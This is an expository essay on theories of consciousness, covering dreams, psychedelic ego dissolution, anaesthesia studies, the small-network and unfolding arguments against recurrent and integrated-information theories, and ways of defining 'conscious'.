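Dream bodies also tend to be less detailed than waking ones. *Minimal selves, dreaming minds, and sleeping bodies* describes amputees who see and move the missing limb in dreams but do not feel the tingling and pain that many of them feel in it when awake.

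A detailed model of the body is therefore not necessary for consciousness. Metzinger responds by adopting the philosopher Jennifer Windt's suggestion that the minimal self consists only of seeming to be located somewhere in space and time. This covers the dream of the open book, because the dreamer sees the book from somewhere. But it makes the criterion very easy to meet, since anyone who sees a scene sees it from some point of view. Metzinger himself asks what distinguishes the experience "I am this, here and now" from "This, here and now". If nothing does, having a self-model just means having a point of view.

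Ordinary dreams raise another problem for theories about attention. Metzinger notes that dreamers mostly lack the experience of controlling their attention. Graziano could answer that a brain can model its attention while controlling it badly. A theorist who required successful control would wrongly classify most dreams as unconscious.

### Losing the self on drugs

Some drugs can remove much more than the sense of having a body. *Looking for the Self* (Millière, 2017) identifies three kinds that cause *ego dissolution*, in which people describe losing their sense of self: classical psychedelics such as LSD, dissociative anaesthetics such as ketamine, and drugs that activate the kappa opioid receptor. *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness* compares the effects of psychedelics with those of meditation, since many contemplative traditions aim for a similar loss of self.

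The most extreme reports of losing the sense of self come from users of 5-MeO-DMT, a powerful psychedelic. The writer Michael Pollan described terror that continued after his "I" had disappeared, and thoughts that no longer had a thinker. The philosopher Chris Letheby concludes that such experiences contain no self-consciousness at all.

In *Psychedelic ego-dissolution*, Day and Zahavi (2026) tested this conclusion on 411 reports, nearly all from an online archive. They removed the writers' explanations and interpretations, then classified the remaining text by which aspects of the self had changed. Ego dissolution occurred in 223 reports (54%).

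| Change | Share of all reports |
|---|---|
| Loss of location in space or time | 15.6% |
| Loss of ownership or control of the body | 9.5% |
| Loss of thoughts about oneself as oneself | 5.6% |
| Loss of ownership or control of thoughts | 2.2% |
| Extreme dissolution, with nearly everything about the self lost | 16.8% |

The reports are strong evidence against requiring a *narrative* self, meaning a sense of who one is and of having a past and future, because people described intense experiences while having no idea who they were. The same reports are a problem for Metzinger's smaller self, because some people said they were nowhere and outside time. The archive is anonymous, nobody verified the doses, and 100 of the reports involved other drugs, but a single accurate report would be enough to provide a counterexample.

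Day and Zahavi deny that any of the reports shows a total loss of self. They argue that people use words like "self" and "ego" loosely. Pollan explained that by "ego" he meant an inner neurotic that insists on running his mental life. He could lose that without losing every form of self-consciousness. Many writers also said they could not describe or properly remember what had happened.

They also argue that nobody could be terrified unless the experience mattered to someone. This argument has the same weakness as Perlis's about pain. Terror needs a subject, but the dispute is about whether that subject must also be aware of herself, and Day and Zahavi treat these as separate questions elsewhere.

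The figure of 16.8% does not decide between the two sides, because Day and Zahavi label these 69 reports "radically minimal self-consciousness", whereas Letheby would say that many of them describe experiences without self-consciousness. Day and Zahavi's objections cast doubt on his conclusion, but the reports do not establish theirs.

### Can the thinnest self be tested?

Day and Zahavi think that what survives is *for-me-ness*, the way an experience is present to the person having it. Kriegel also considers this common to all conscious states. It is much thinner than a bodily or narrative self. Kriegel distinguishes it from *mineness*, in which a person is aware of herself and not only of her experience.

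Day and Zahavi hold that we can know *a priori*, without observation, that consciousness has for-me-ness. If so, no report of a drug experience without any self could refute them, because they could infer that the person had overlooked the for-me-ness or described it badly. The dispute is also partly about words, since Millière now accepts that every conscious state has for-me-ness but prefers not to call it self-consciousness.

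Kriegel explains why for-me-ness would be hard to notice. To isolate a feature of experience, we usually compare experiences that have it with others that do not. He imagines people born with a tiny device in their necks that hums throughout their lives. They would always hear the hum but could never identify it by comparison. For-me-ness would be even harder to find, because a person who lost it would stop having experiences.

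This last point suggests a test, because people seem to stop having experiences in some dreamless sleep and some anaesthesia. A researcher could look for something that is present before every report of experience and absent when people report none. But she would also need an independent way of recognising for-me-ness in the brain. Otherwise she would have found only a correlate of consciousness, which proponents of any theory could cite as support. On the self-representational theory, for-me-ness consists in a state representing itself, which gives her part of what she needs. The theory becomes testable once somebody identifies which neural states represent themselves.

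Reports of awareness without content, such as those from some meditators during sleep, bear on the choice between versions of the thin self. Perlis thinks that a bare "here I am" might occur alone, without sights, feelings or other thoughts. Kriegel thinks that for-me-ness always accompanies some other content and cannot be a whole experience. If the reports are accurate, they favour Perlis on this point, but if the meditators failed to mention a faint feeling or image, the reports favour neither view.

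### Hearing one's own name

If an unconscious brain can process information about the self, that processing is not sufficient for consciousness. A person's own name is a convenient stimulus for testing this, because researchers can compare it with other names that sound just as complex.

In a 1999 study, Fabien Perrin and colleagues played sleepers their own first name among other first names. In both N2 and REM sleep, the EEG response to the sleeper's own name differed from the response to the other names. In 2006 they used the same approach with 15 brain-injured patients and looked for the P3, a wave that appears at least 300 milliseconds after a significant sound. The P3 followed the patient's own name in all four patients with locked-in syndrome, all six in a minimally conscious state and three of five in a vegetative state.

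In 2007, Haibo Di and colleagues used fMRI to scan seven vegetative and four minimally conscious patients while a familiar voice said each patient's name. In all four minimally conscious patients, activity spread beyond the primary auditory cortex to areas that handle more complex sounds. The same happened in two of the seven vegetative patients, and both were minimally conscious three months later. These two may already have been conscious during the scan, or their brains may have been in better condition to recover.

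These results are much less of a problem for the three claims than they would be for a theory on which any response to information about oneself is enough for consciousness. Recognising a name means learning that a particular sound is important, which a brain could do without representing its own states or modelling its attention. Perlis's robot is a similar example, since "Ralph" can be a special word for Ralph before he has any concept of himself. It is also uncertain whether the people were unconscious, since the sleepers may have been dreaming and some of the vegetative patients may have been aware.

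### The default-mode network under anaesthesia

The *default-mode network* is a group of brain areas more active when people let their minds wander or think about themselves than when they concentrate on an outside task. It includes the medial prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain and the posterior cingulate cortex further back. If it generates a model of the self, its activity in an unconscious person would suggest that such a model is not sufficient for consciousness.

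Part of the network keeps working under anaesthesia. In 2007 Justin Vincent and colleagues found that activity in areas resembling the human network still rose and fell together in monkeys anaesthetised with isoflurane. *General anaesthesia as fragmentation of selfhood*, by Sleigh, Warnaby and Tracey, reviews studies in people. As the dose of propofol increases, the front of the brain loses its connections with the posterior medial areas around the time a person stops obeying commands. Connections within the back of the brain persist even at high concentrations, such as 4 micrograms per millilitre of blood. A few studies suggest that they fail only at burst suppression, when the EEG alternates between bursts of activity and near silence.

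This is weak evidence of a self-model in an unconscious person. "Connection" here means correlated activity in two places, which can happen when both follow a common rhythm but exchange little information. The same areas also contribute to memory and imagination, so their activity does not show that the brain is representing a self. People given these doses may also have had experiences that the drug made them forget.

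The findings count more strongly against the idea that correlated activity in this network could serve as a marker of consciousness. Siclari and colleagues also linked experience to the back of the brain, but that link depended on the strength of the slow waves. An area can stay connected to its neighbours while slow waves repeatedly silence it.

### Anaesthesia as the loss of a self in stages

Sleigh and colleagues interpret the posterior activity as the "pilot light" of selfhood. They divide the self into five components and propose that anaesthetics remove some well before others. The table gives their estimates relative to a person who is awake and distressed.

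| Component | Awake but calm and detached under anaesthesia | Dreaming | Strong slow waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core self: a primitive feeling of existing | Full | Slightly reduced | Slightly reduced |
| Narrative self: a sense of continuing through time | Slightly reduced | Slightly reduced | Absent |
| Sentience: feeling stimuli as happening to oneself | Absent | Slightly reduced | Absent |
| Higher-order abilities, such as reflecting on oneself | Slightly reduced | Slightly reduced | Absent |
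| Agency: feeling able to act | Weak or absent | Weak or absent | Absent |

They think that people lose parts of the self in a different order in sleep than under anaesthesia. People falling asleep lose self-awareness before agency and sentience, or at the same time. Under anaesthesia, people often lose agency and sentience early but keep a detached awareness of themselves until the dose is quite high. This would explain why some patients obey a command during surgery but otherwise lie still and seem untroubled.

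The difference depends on the anterior insula, a region that helps to connect bodily sensations to the self. With propofol, part of it stops responding at about 2 micrograms per millilitre, around when people stop obeying commands and before large slow waves dominate the EEG. In deep natural sleep and under dexmedetomidine, the networks that detect important events stay better connected. The proposal therefore makes different predictions for different drugs:

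- *Propofol* should often produce calm, detached wakefulness at doses near the point where people stop responding.
- *Dexmedetomidine* should rarely do so. People should be easy to rouse, as from natural sleep, and have a more normal sense of self when they wake.
- *Ketamine* is harder to place. At doses too low for anaesthesia, it reduces insula activity as part of relieving pain, but Sleigh and colleagues do not say in what order a full dose would remove the five components.

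The forearm studies do not fit the first prediction well, because about half of the patients who responded signalled pain. If sentience had been absent, they should not have felt the pain as theirs. Perhaps the drug removed the distress and left the pain, or the tube in the windpipe partly woke them. The review also relies on limited imaging data, and the table is the authors' summary rather than a set of measurements. (Warnaby and Tracey are named on pending patents for detecting the loss of perception under anaesthesia.)

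The core self poses a more basic difficulty. Sleigh and colleagues say it includes the most basic kind of phenomenal consciousness, but they also think it persists during strong slow waves, when even fragments of dreams have gone. Either deeply anaesthetised people still have a bare experience of existing, and so are not unconscious, or the core self can be present without consciousness, and so is not sufficient for it. Sleigh and colleagues raise the possibility of an unconscious feeling of existence but do not resolve the question.

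One person they quote regained awareness after an anaesthetic before being able to see, hear or feel anything, and found it extremely peaceful. This would be a good example of the core self occurring alone, but it happened while the drug was wearing off, so it does not show what the person experienced under deeper anaesthesia.

### Verdicts on the human states

In the table, "self-modelling" means a model of oneself as located somewhere, unless a cell mentions the body or attention. Many cells contain no verdict because researchers do not yet know how to recognise a self-representing state or a self-referring loop in a brain.

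| State | Self-representation | Self-modelling | Self-referring loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | Correct if the awareness at the edge of attention is always there | Correct | Correct if the loop runs continuously, as Perlis proposes |
| Ordinary dreaming | Untested; the dreamer need not realise that she is dreaming | Correct, but a false negative if she must control her attention | Untested; it requires only a very short memory |
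| Bodiless dream | Untested | Correct, but a false negative if the model must include a body | Untested |
| Extreme loss of self on 5-MeO-DMT | Disputed, because the reports cannot show whether for-me-ness remains | Probable false negative | Disputed, for the same reason |
| Awareness without content, if the reports are accurate | Counts against Kriegel's claim that for-me-ness never occurs alone | False negative unless a sense of location remains | Correct; Perlis allows for this state |
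| NREM sleep, no experience reported | No verdict | No verdict; responding to one's name does not require a self-model | No verdict |
| Obeying commands under anaesthesia | Untested | Probably correct, but a possible false negative if the model must include bodily feeling | Untested |
| Deep propofol anaesthesia, no experience reported | No verdict | Possible false positive if posterior network activity counts as a self-model | No verdict |
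| Dreaming on ketamine | Untested | Correct for most dreams set in a scene; possible false negative if the sense of self dissolves | Untested |
| Vegetative state, responds only to own name | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict; a special response to a name is not strong self-reference |

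## Do these criteria make simple feedback systems conscious?

### Reflex loops in unconscious people

The human body contains many feedback loops that have little to do with perception or the self. One controls blood pressure. When the pressure rises, it stretches the walls of arteries in the neck and chest. Nerve endings there signal to the brainstem, which slows the heart and relaxes the blood vessels, so the pressure falls and the signal weakens. A second loop narrows the pupils in bright light, which reduces the light reaching the retina. In a third, the brainstem makes a person breathe harder when carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, until the level falls.

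All three loops keep working in deep sleep, although rising carbon dioxide increases breathing somewhat less than it does in a waking person. Anaesthetics weaken the loops by an amount that depends on the drug and the dose. The pupils usually still react to light, but less strongly. Propofol and the inhaled anaesthetics can greatly reduce the blood-pressure reflex and the drive to breathe.

If feedback anywhere in the body were enough to make a person conscious, nobody with a working blood-pressure reflex could be unconscious. People would have experiences all night, every night, and throughout most operations. Some sleepers and patients do forget their experiences, but it is far more likely that the criterion gives false positives than that people forget this much.

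Lamme's theory concerns recurrence in the cortex, and these reflex loops run mainly through the brainstem, so they do not refute it. But he still has to explain why feedback produces experience in one part of the nervous system and not in another.

A defender of the unrestricted criterion could reply that the loop is conscious even though the person is not. A sleeping woman's blood-pressure reflex might have a faint experience, which she could never report because the reflex is not connected to the systems that produce speech. Her reports are evidence only about her own experiences, so nothing she says on waking could refute the claim.

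The reply preserves the criterion, but the criterion then can't explain sleep. The reflex also works while she is awake, so its supposed experience would continue day and night. The theorist would need another condition for when a loop contributes to the person's own experience, and that condition, rather than feedback, would distinguish waking from dreamless sleep.

### The small-network argument

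Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, asked what theories of consciousness imply about tiny networks that are not part of a person at all. Their argument runs as follows:

1. According to the theory, some feature is sufficient for consciousness.
2. A network of a few neurons can have that feature.
3. So, if the theory is true, this network is conscious.
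4. The network is not conscious.
5. So the feature is not sufficient, and the theory is false or incomplete.

The first premise matters because the argument does not affect a theorist who claims only that a feature is necessary for consciousness. The argument does apply to Lamme's theory as Fink formulates it, because that version covers any system with recurrent processing, whatever its size and whether or not it is a brain.

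To support the second premise, Herzog and colleagues describe a small network for each of several theories:

| Proposed basis of consciousness | Neurons | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | 2 | Each neuron sends signals to the other |
| Synchronised firing | 3 | Three linked neurons fire together |
| Resonance between input and expectation | 7 | Three input neurons, three that compete to respond, and one that can adjust the process |
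| Complexity | 9 | Three clusters of three, with strong links inside each cluster and weak links between them |
| A loop of perception and action | 2 | A thermostat, with one neuron as the temperature sensor and one as the heater switch |

The nine-neuron network is the least obvious case. In 1998 Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed that consciousness requires a group of neurons that interact strongly with one another but weakly with everything else, and that have many possible joint states. Herzog and colleagues suppose that each neuron's activity can encode a string of binary digits. The three neurons in a cluster agree on the first digit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, on the second in the next 50, on the third in the next 25, and so on. They finish within 200 milliseconds, however long the string is. With ten digits, the cluster has 1,024 possible states and still acts as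 a unit.

This construction moves the complexity from the network into the neurons. A real neuron is noisy and might not be able to hold a thousand distinguishable states and update them within milliseconds. The example shows that the mathematical measure does not guarantee that a network is large, but it is less convincing as a description of nine actual neurons.

Two other examples also have a limited scope. Stephen Grossberg, who developed the resonance model, claims that all conscious states are resonant but not that all resonant states are conscious, so the seven-neuron network does not contradict him. The thermostat has no internal recurrence, since the signal runs only from sensor to switch. Its loop passes through the air in the room, much as the pupil's loop passes through the light entering the eye. The thermostat is therefore a problem for theories about perception and action but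 not for Lamme's theory, which the two-neuron network challenges directly.

### Programs that represent their own states

Doerig and colleagues extend the argument to higher-order theories. If a higher-order thought is simply one stage of processing that represents another, a two-stage computer program can have one. For example, the first stage could read a light sensor and store "red", and the second could read the first stage's memory and store "I am detecting red". The program would then represent itself as being in a certain state directly, without inferring this from its behaviour.

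Rosenthal could answer that a stored sentence is not a thought. That is plausible, but he would then have to say what a thought requires beyond representing something and affecting what happens next. If he describes only human thinking, we can no longer use the theory to decide whether anything other than a human is conscious.

Tomasik (2014) describes an even simpler program, which prints the question "Does it feel like something to see red?" and answers it by running a basic function that examines the program itself. He suggests that consciousness comes in degrees, depending on the complexity of both the self-reflection and the mind being reflected on. On his view, the program might have a negligible amount of consciousness.

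Tomasik also doubts that Rosenthal can exclude awareness based on inference. The brain makes inferences when it interprets an optical illusion or a misspelled word, so the boundary between direct and inferred awareness is unclear. Without that boundary, the thoughts of a scientist watching a live scan of a fish's brain might count as the higher-order thoughts the fish lacked.

Self-referential theories face similar cases. Perlis requires that an agent model its own action, that the modelling be part of that action, and that the model include this fact. A short program for choosing a route within ten seconds seems to meet all three conditions as Perlis states them. It records how much time it has used, includes the time spent updating the record, and lists the updating as part of the task. When the total approaches ten seconds, it stops and chooses the best route found so far. Perlis could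 object that the record refers to the task only because the programmer interprets it that way. But the record affects when the program stops, so he would need a stricter account of what makes something a model.

Whether Graziano's theory counts a simple system as conscious depends on how much the system's model of attention must contain. A robot with two cameras could use a single memory cell to record which camera has priority, which would give it information about its own attention. Doerig and colleagues point out that Graziano also requires the model to portray attention as an intangible awareness. That probably takes a larger system, but they think the theory must define attention modelling more exactly before anyone can say which systems have it.

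Kriegel's theory is harder to apply to a program because he hasn't specified how tightly the parts of a self-representing state must be integrated. We therefore can't tell whether the two-stage program qualifies.

### A loop of two neurons

A worked example shows how little recurrence requires. Suppose two neurons, A and B, update together in steps:

- A fires if B fired, or an outside input was on, one step earlier.
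- B fires if A fired one step earlier.

Both neurons start silent, and the input is on only at time 0. In the table, 1 means on or firing and 0 means off or silent.

| Time | Input | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The pulse passes from A to B and back, and it keeps circulating until something stops it. If we cut the connection from B to A, the pulse reaches B once and disappears. According to the unqualified recurrent criterion, cutting that one connection turns a conscious system into an unconscious one.

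We can now build a network that produces the same output without a loop. Instead of using A and B repeatedly, we make a fresh copy of each for every time step, so the network has eight units: A₁ to A₄ and B₁ to B₄. Each unit gets its signal from the previous step:

- A₁ copies the input at time 0, and B₁ stays silent.
- A₂ fires if B₁ fired or the input was on at time 1, and B₂ copies A₁.
- A₃ fires if B₂ fired or the input was on at time 2, and B₃ copies A₂.
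- A₄ fires if B₃ fired or the input was on at time 3, and B₄ copies A₃.

The same pulse now travels from A₁ to B₂ to A₃ to B₄. If we treat B as the output, both networks produce 0, 1, 0, 1 over the four steps. Their outputs match for all 16 possible sequences of four inputs. But in the second network, no signal returns to a unit it has already passed through.

The loop can run indefinitely with two neurons, while the unrolled network needs two more for every extra step.

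### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The unfolding argument*, use this kind of construction against theories that identify consciousness with a pattern of cause and effect inside a system. Their main targets are recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory. The argument has five steps:

1. Experiments on consciousness depend on what participants say or do, such as pressing a button when they see a face.
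2. For any recurrent system, there could be a feedforward system that responds in the same way to every input.
3. So the two systems would give the same results in every such experiment.
4. According to these theories, only the recurrent system is conscious.
5. So no such experiment could support the difference that the theories claim to find. The theories are either false or untestable.

Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon replacing a patient's early visual areas with feedforward implants that respond to signals exactly as the original tissue did. The patient would still say that she could see, but she would have lost the recurrent processing that, according to Lamme's theory, her visual experience depended on. In integrated information theory, even the content of experience could differ from the report, so a system could say it was seeing a cat while it was smelling ham.

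*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) describes the same problem in terms of Φ, the amount of integrated information. A feedforward system with a Φ of zero can reproduce the behaviour of any conscious system with feedback.

None of this undermines the comparisons between waking, dreaming and unconscious people, because nobody's brain becomes feedforward while their reports stay the same. If recurrent processing in people always accompanied reports of experience and always stopped when experience did, that would be good evidence that the two are connected in human brains. The unfolding argument challenges the further inference that recurrence itself produces experience. The same evidence would fit a theory on which experience depends on a function that brains happen to carry out by recurrence.

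### Replies to the unfolding argument

Defenders of these theories can reject the first step, because researchers also measure brain activity. They do not have to treat a person and an unfamiliar machine as equals just because both give the same answers. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) describes a similar defence of integrated information theory, which accepts what we know about human internal structure as legitimate evidence. If researchers had to ignore everything inside the system, almost any theory of consciousness would face problems, not only theories about causal structure.

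This reply lets researchers use the evidence from sleep and anaesthesia again, but they still rely largely on reports to know when someone is conscious. The reply therefore helps with human brains, where we have reason to trust the reports, but gives us no way to judge whether to trust a report from an unrolled system.

Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, adds that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, whereas the substitute system would give the same reports but have no experience to check them against. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that integrated information theory cannot use this argument. They argue that if the same reports can occur with any experience or none, then experience makes no difference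 to what anyone reports, and we have no reason to trust the reports on which the theory relies.

This answer is powerful but goes a little too far, because a different mechanism could produce the same words without experience even if experience helps to produce them in people. A recording of a scream, for example, does not show that pain plays no part in human screams. Defenders still have to explain how experience and report are connected in human brains, because otherwise the agreement between them would be a coincidence.

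Another reply, from *Integrated world modeling theory expanded*, is that unrolling a human brain for even a few hundred milliseconds might require more than astronomical resources. The two-neuron example suggests it would take far less, because the unrolled network grows in proportion to the number of steps. If one unit per neuron per millisecond were enough, copying 300 milliseconds of a brain with 86 billion neurons would take about 26 trillion units. Nobody could build this today, but the unfolding argument requires only that such a network be possible.

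The same work also notes that unrolled systems behave differently from recurrent ones when someone interferes with them. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, develop this point with a two-variable loop similar to the one above. To keep B silent from time 2 onwards, an experimenter has to silence one neuron in the loop, but in the unrolled network she has to silence B₂, B₃ and B₄ separately, because no single unit plays the role of B throughout.

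Kanai and Ma conclude that the two networks behave the same outwardly but are organised differently inside. They are right, and an experimenter could measure the difference. But they leave open whether it matters for consciousness. To argue that it does, a theorist would need some reason to think that experience depends on one component persisting over time, and not on several components carrying out the same steps in turn.

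A theorist could also interpret recurrence more abstractly. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes a reading of recurrent processing theory on which the algorithm matters from one on which the physical pattern of causes matters. If the algorithm matters, the unrolled network arguably performs the same calculation in the same order, so it would be conscious too. This reading avoids the unfolding argument, but it no longer makes physical feedback between neurons necessary for consciousness. If the physical pattern matters, feedback remains necessary and the unfolding argument applies.

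### Accepting that small systems are conscious

Neither network is a reason to reject a theory if its proponents accept that the two-neuron loop is conscious. Proponents of integrated information theory accept that two neurons connected in both directions have a minimal experience. The MIT Press Reader's *Is Consciousness Everywhere?* says the theory allows some experience in single-celled organisms and perhaps in physical systems that never evolved.

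The theory is more selective than *panpsychism*, the view that consciousness is everywhere in nature, though critics often call it that. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* gives the example of a light detector in which one part responds to light and passes a signal to a second part. Under the theory, the detector has no experience because the second part sends nothing back. The same is true of a purely feedforward system of any size, however complicated its behaviour. The theory would therefore count the two-neuron loop as conscious and its eight-unit copy as unconscious.

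Lamme's position is less settled. Herzog and colleagues cite his 2006 work as an example of the view that each small network is very slightly conscious. In *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018), Lamme treats it as a problem that so many systems would count as conscious. He asks whether we should accept this or whether theories need further ingredients to set a lower limit on which beings and devices are conscious.

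The *large-network argument* raises a second difficulty. If a few neurons can be conscious, a human brain may contain billions of conscious subsystems, yet a person seems to have only one consciousness. Herzog and colleagues imagine connecting two three-neuron networks that each have their own experience. The result might be one experience, two, or a different one for each new combination of neurons. Philosophers call the question of how small experiences could make up a larger one the *combination problem*.

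In integrated information theory, a system is conscious only if its Φ is higher than that of any overlapping system, so the neurons in a person's main conscious network do not also have small experiences of their own. A larger system can have a lower Φ than its parts. For example, two tightly connected groups with one weak link between them are easy to separate, so the pair can have a lower Φ than either group. Doerig and colleagues assume the opposite when they object that the rule might leave only the universe conscious. A more serious objection is that other mathematical measures fit the theory's starting assumptions about experience equally well and give very different results, so the theory's rule for choosing between subsystems is partly arbitrary.

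The theory also allows that a reflex loop in the sleeping woman's brainstem could have a minimal experience of its own while her cortex, which normally supports her experience, has broken up into parts that barely affect one another. It is therefore coherent to say that she is unconscious but contains conscious loops. Human reports could never confirm that the loops are conscious, because the theory implies that their experiences are not part of hers.

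### Whether physical theories lead to panpsychism

In an online essay, the writer St. Jules argued that the problem goes well beyond integrated information theory. He considered the physical processes that leading theories treat as necessary for consciousness and concluded that none of them gives a good reason to rule out panpsychism, though he did not claim that panpsychism is true.

His argument about recurrence uses the same unrolling as the two-neuron example. Every real episode of recurrent processing lasts a finite time, so we can describe it as a sequence in which each neuron at one moment affects others at the next. He thinks it would be strange for experience to depend on whether the "same" neuron appears twice in the sequence. Even if it does, recurrence is everywhere, because an electron affects nearby particles, which affect it in return.

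He made a similar argument about higher-order theories. Suppose one process counts as representing another when it predicts what the other will do. Almost anything that depends on a process will predict it slightly better than chance. Any minimum standard of accuracy would seem arbitrary, so he concluded that higher-order relations also exist almost everywhere.

In October 2022 he added that he had stretched some theories too far. He now thought that global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, was better understood as an account of what accompanies consciousness in humans. He also thought he might have misinterpreted most of the theories in his section on higher-order processes. He did not specifically correct the argument about recurrence.

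The correction was justified, since Rosenthal requires a thought about oneself, and a slight statistical relation between two particles is nothing like one. The essay also relies too heavily on the lack of sharp boundaries. No exact number of grains turns a collection of sand into a heap, but a single grain still isn't a heap. A theorist can accept that higher-order representation has borderline cases without attributing it to every electron. The point about recurrence is harder to answer, because the recurrent criterion, as usually stated, requires only a signal that returns.

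### Adding size, complexity or a missing ingredient

Theorists who do not want to accept that thermostats are conscious usually add a requirement, the simplest being a minimum number of neurons. In reply, Herzog and colleagues imagine a chain of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its two neighbours. There is no obvious reason why this chain could produce consciousness any better than a chain of three. Doerig and colleagues add that millions of neurons that all do the same thing behave like one neuron.

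These examples show that size is not sufficient for consciousness, but it might still be necessary along with something else. However, nobody has a principled reason for choosing a particular minimum size. Size also cannot distinguish dreamless sleep from waking, because a person has the same number of neurons in both.

Complexity is more promising, since PCI scores fall when people stop reporting experiences. But Herzog and colleagues point out that just three neurons governed by suitable equations can produce steady activity, oscillations or chaos. A theory would have to specify which kind of complexity matters, how much of it is needed and why that amount would make a system conscious. The PCI cut-off doesn't answer these questions, because it only classifies people as conscious or unconscious.

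Other theorists also require a mental ability, such as attention or reasoning, for consciousness. Herzog and colleagues argue that a small network can have these abilities too. One extra input from a second group of neurons can make a network favour some signals over others, which is a simple form of attention. A pocket calculator is better than most people at finding the square root of 2, presumably without experiencing anything.

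A requirement added to feedback may also explain most of the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. Doerig and colleagues say that if a mechanism is necessary but not sufficient, its proponents should show how much it contributes to that difference. Lamme's narrower criterion, for instance, excludes the two-neuron loop only because it requires perceptual organisation. A modest artificial network might also be able to separate simple figures from their backgrounds, which would raise the question of whether the criterion makes that network conscious.

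There may still be a well-motivated ingredient that simple feedback systems lack. Evidence from human cases could help to find one. If a process disappeared whenever people had no experience, returned in dreams and depended on recurrence, that would be a reason to include it, independent of any wish to avoid counting thermostats as conscious.

### How far to trust intuition about small networks

The small-network argument depends on its fourth premise, that the network is not conscious. Herzog and colleagues do not prove this, and say only that one would not like to attribute consciousness to such a network.

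Albantakis thinks our reluctance to call simple networks conscious is a poor guide to whether they are. In humans and other animals, consciousness seems to go together with intelligence, so a conscious network with no intelligence strikes us as absurd. She also argues that every complete theory must imply that some simplest possible system is conscious. Requiring a minimum size just to avoid an uncomfortable result, without explaining anything further, would be unscientific.

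She is right that intuition cannot settle whether a simple feedback system is conscious. A person lying motionless under ketamine can look unconscious and yet be dreaming, which we know because people have been woken and asked. A two-neuron loop can't give a report, and it has no waking and sleeping states to compare, so we can't check our intuition about it in the same way.

The lack of evidence weakens the fourth premise, but it also leaves a theorist with no observation showing that the loop *is* conscious. The evidence for recurrent processing theory comes from brains in which recurrence occurs alongside billions of neurons, a body, memory and much else. Even if recurrence always accompanied experience in those brains, this would not show that recurrence could produce experience without the rest.

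This suggests a more cautious version of the small-network argument. Without claiming that two neurons are unconscious, a critic can say that the human evidence does not support what the theory implies about them, and ask its proponents either to provide a further argument or to claim less. Integrated information theorists offer such an argument, since they try to derive their criterion from the essential features of experience. Someone who bases the recurrent criterion only on experiments with people has much less support for applying it to two neurons.

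### Limiting a theory to human brains

The simplest way to weaken the theory is to restrict it to people. Albantakis discusses a cautious interpretation of global workspace theory, on which widespread broadcasting is sufficient for consciousness in healthy human adults. A proponent of recurrent processing theory could make a similar claim about the human cortex. The theory would then not apply to networks in a dish, thermostats or computer programs, so they would not be counterexamples.

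The tests on sleep and anaesthesia still apply to a theory with this restriction, because they are all about people. The theory must still account for reflexes, slow waves and seizures, which all occur in people.

Restricting the theory to human brains means it can no longer explain what makes a system conscious in general. *Against the search for a general theory of consciousness* explains that a general theory should apply to as many potentially conscious systems as possible and identify features that are present only when consciousness is. The restricted theory can at most do the second, and only within one species. It provides no basis for saying whether an octopus is conscious, and it may not even cover newborn babies or people with unusual brains.

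Doerig and colleagues illustrate the last problem with a scan of a man who had a greatly reduced volume of brain tissue but lived a normal life. Proponents of a theory that identifies consciousness with activity in certain structures have to explain what does the same job in his brain. Doerig and colleagues compare this kind of theory to an explanation of a word processor that describes its Windows version. The description might be correct, but we couldn't learn from it which features another version must share.

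They conclude that many theories face a dilemma because the proposed mechanism is too loosely specified. If we interpret it as a simple process that could occur anywhere, the theory counts too many systems as conscious. If we interpret it as something that human brains do, the theory excludes the small networks but leaves every other nonhuman case undecided. For example, "higher-order thought" can mean one stage of a program representing another, which would make the two-stage program conscious. It can also mean thinking as people do it, but then we can't tell from the theory whether a dog is conscious.

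The dilemma seriously challenges current theories, but it does not show that a good theory is impossible. A mechanism could be defined precisely enough to look for in any system and still be too complex for a handful of neurons to implement. Suppose the simplest network with such a mechanism had 50,000 units, organised scenes into objects, and kept track of its own perceptions. Albantakis's point would still apply, because this network would be the theory's minimal conscious system. But far fewer people would be confident that it had no experience, so the fourth premise of the small-network argument would be much weaker.

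## Choosing a definition for the question at hand

People who disagree about whether someone is conscious may disagree about the facts or just mean different things by the word. An anaesthetist might call a dreaming patient unconscious because she doesn't react, while a philosopher might call her conscious because she is dreaming, even though they agree about everything that is happening to her. Both usages are legitimate, but the anaesthetist's would be a poor guide to whether the patient is having a nightmare.

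### Four ways to define "conscious"

Schwitzgebel's *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* defines phenomenal consciousness by example. Sensations, mental images, vivid emotions and dreams all have it. The growth of fingernails does not, and neither does a person's knowledge that six times four is twenty-four while she is thinking about something else. Phenomenal consciousness is the most obvious feature that the positive examples share and the negative ones lack. We could teach someone the word "pink" in the same way, by showing her pink things and things of other colours.

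He leaves disputed cases, such as snails and the feeling of one's shoes when one isn't attending to them, off both lists. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether snails are conscious. He counts this as an advantage, because people should be able to wonder about that and investigate it.

A definition by function is easier to test. In 2017 Stanislas Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider proposed studying two abilities in place of consciousness: making information available throughout a system, and monitoring one's own processing. In *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, Bayne and Shea accept that a vague term sometimes needs splitting, as when physicists separated heat from temperature. But they see no good argument that these two abilities cover everything people meant by "consciousness", so the proposal may replace the original question with a different one.

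Doctors rely on signs they can check at the bedside. Shea and Bayne (2010), in *The Vegetative State and the Science of Consciousness*, explain that the guidelines for diagnosing the vegetative state concern evidence of consciousness, not consciousness itself, so a patient can meet them and still have experiences.

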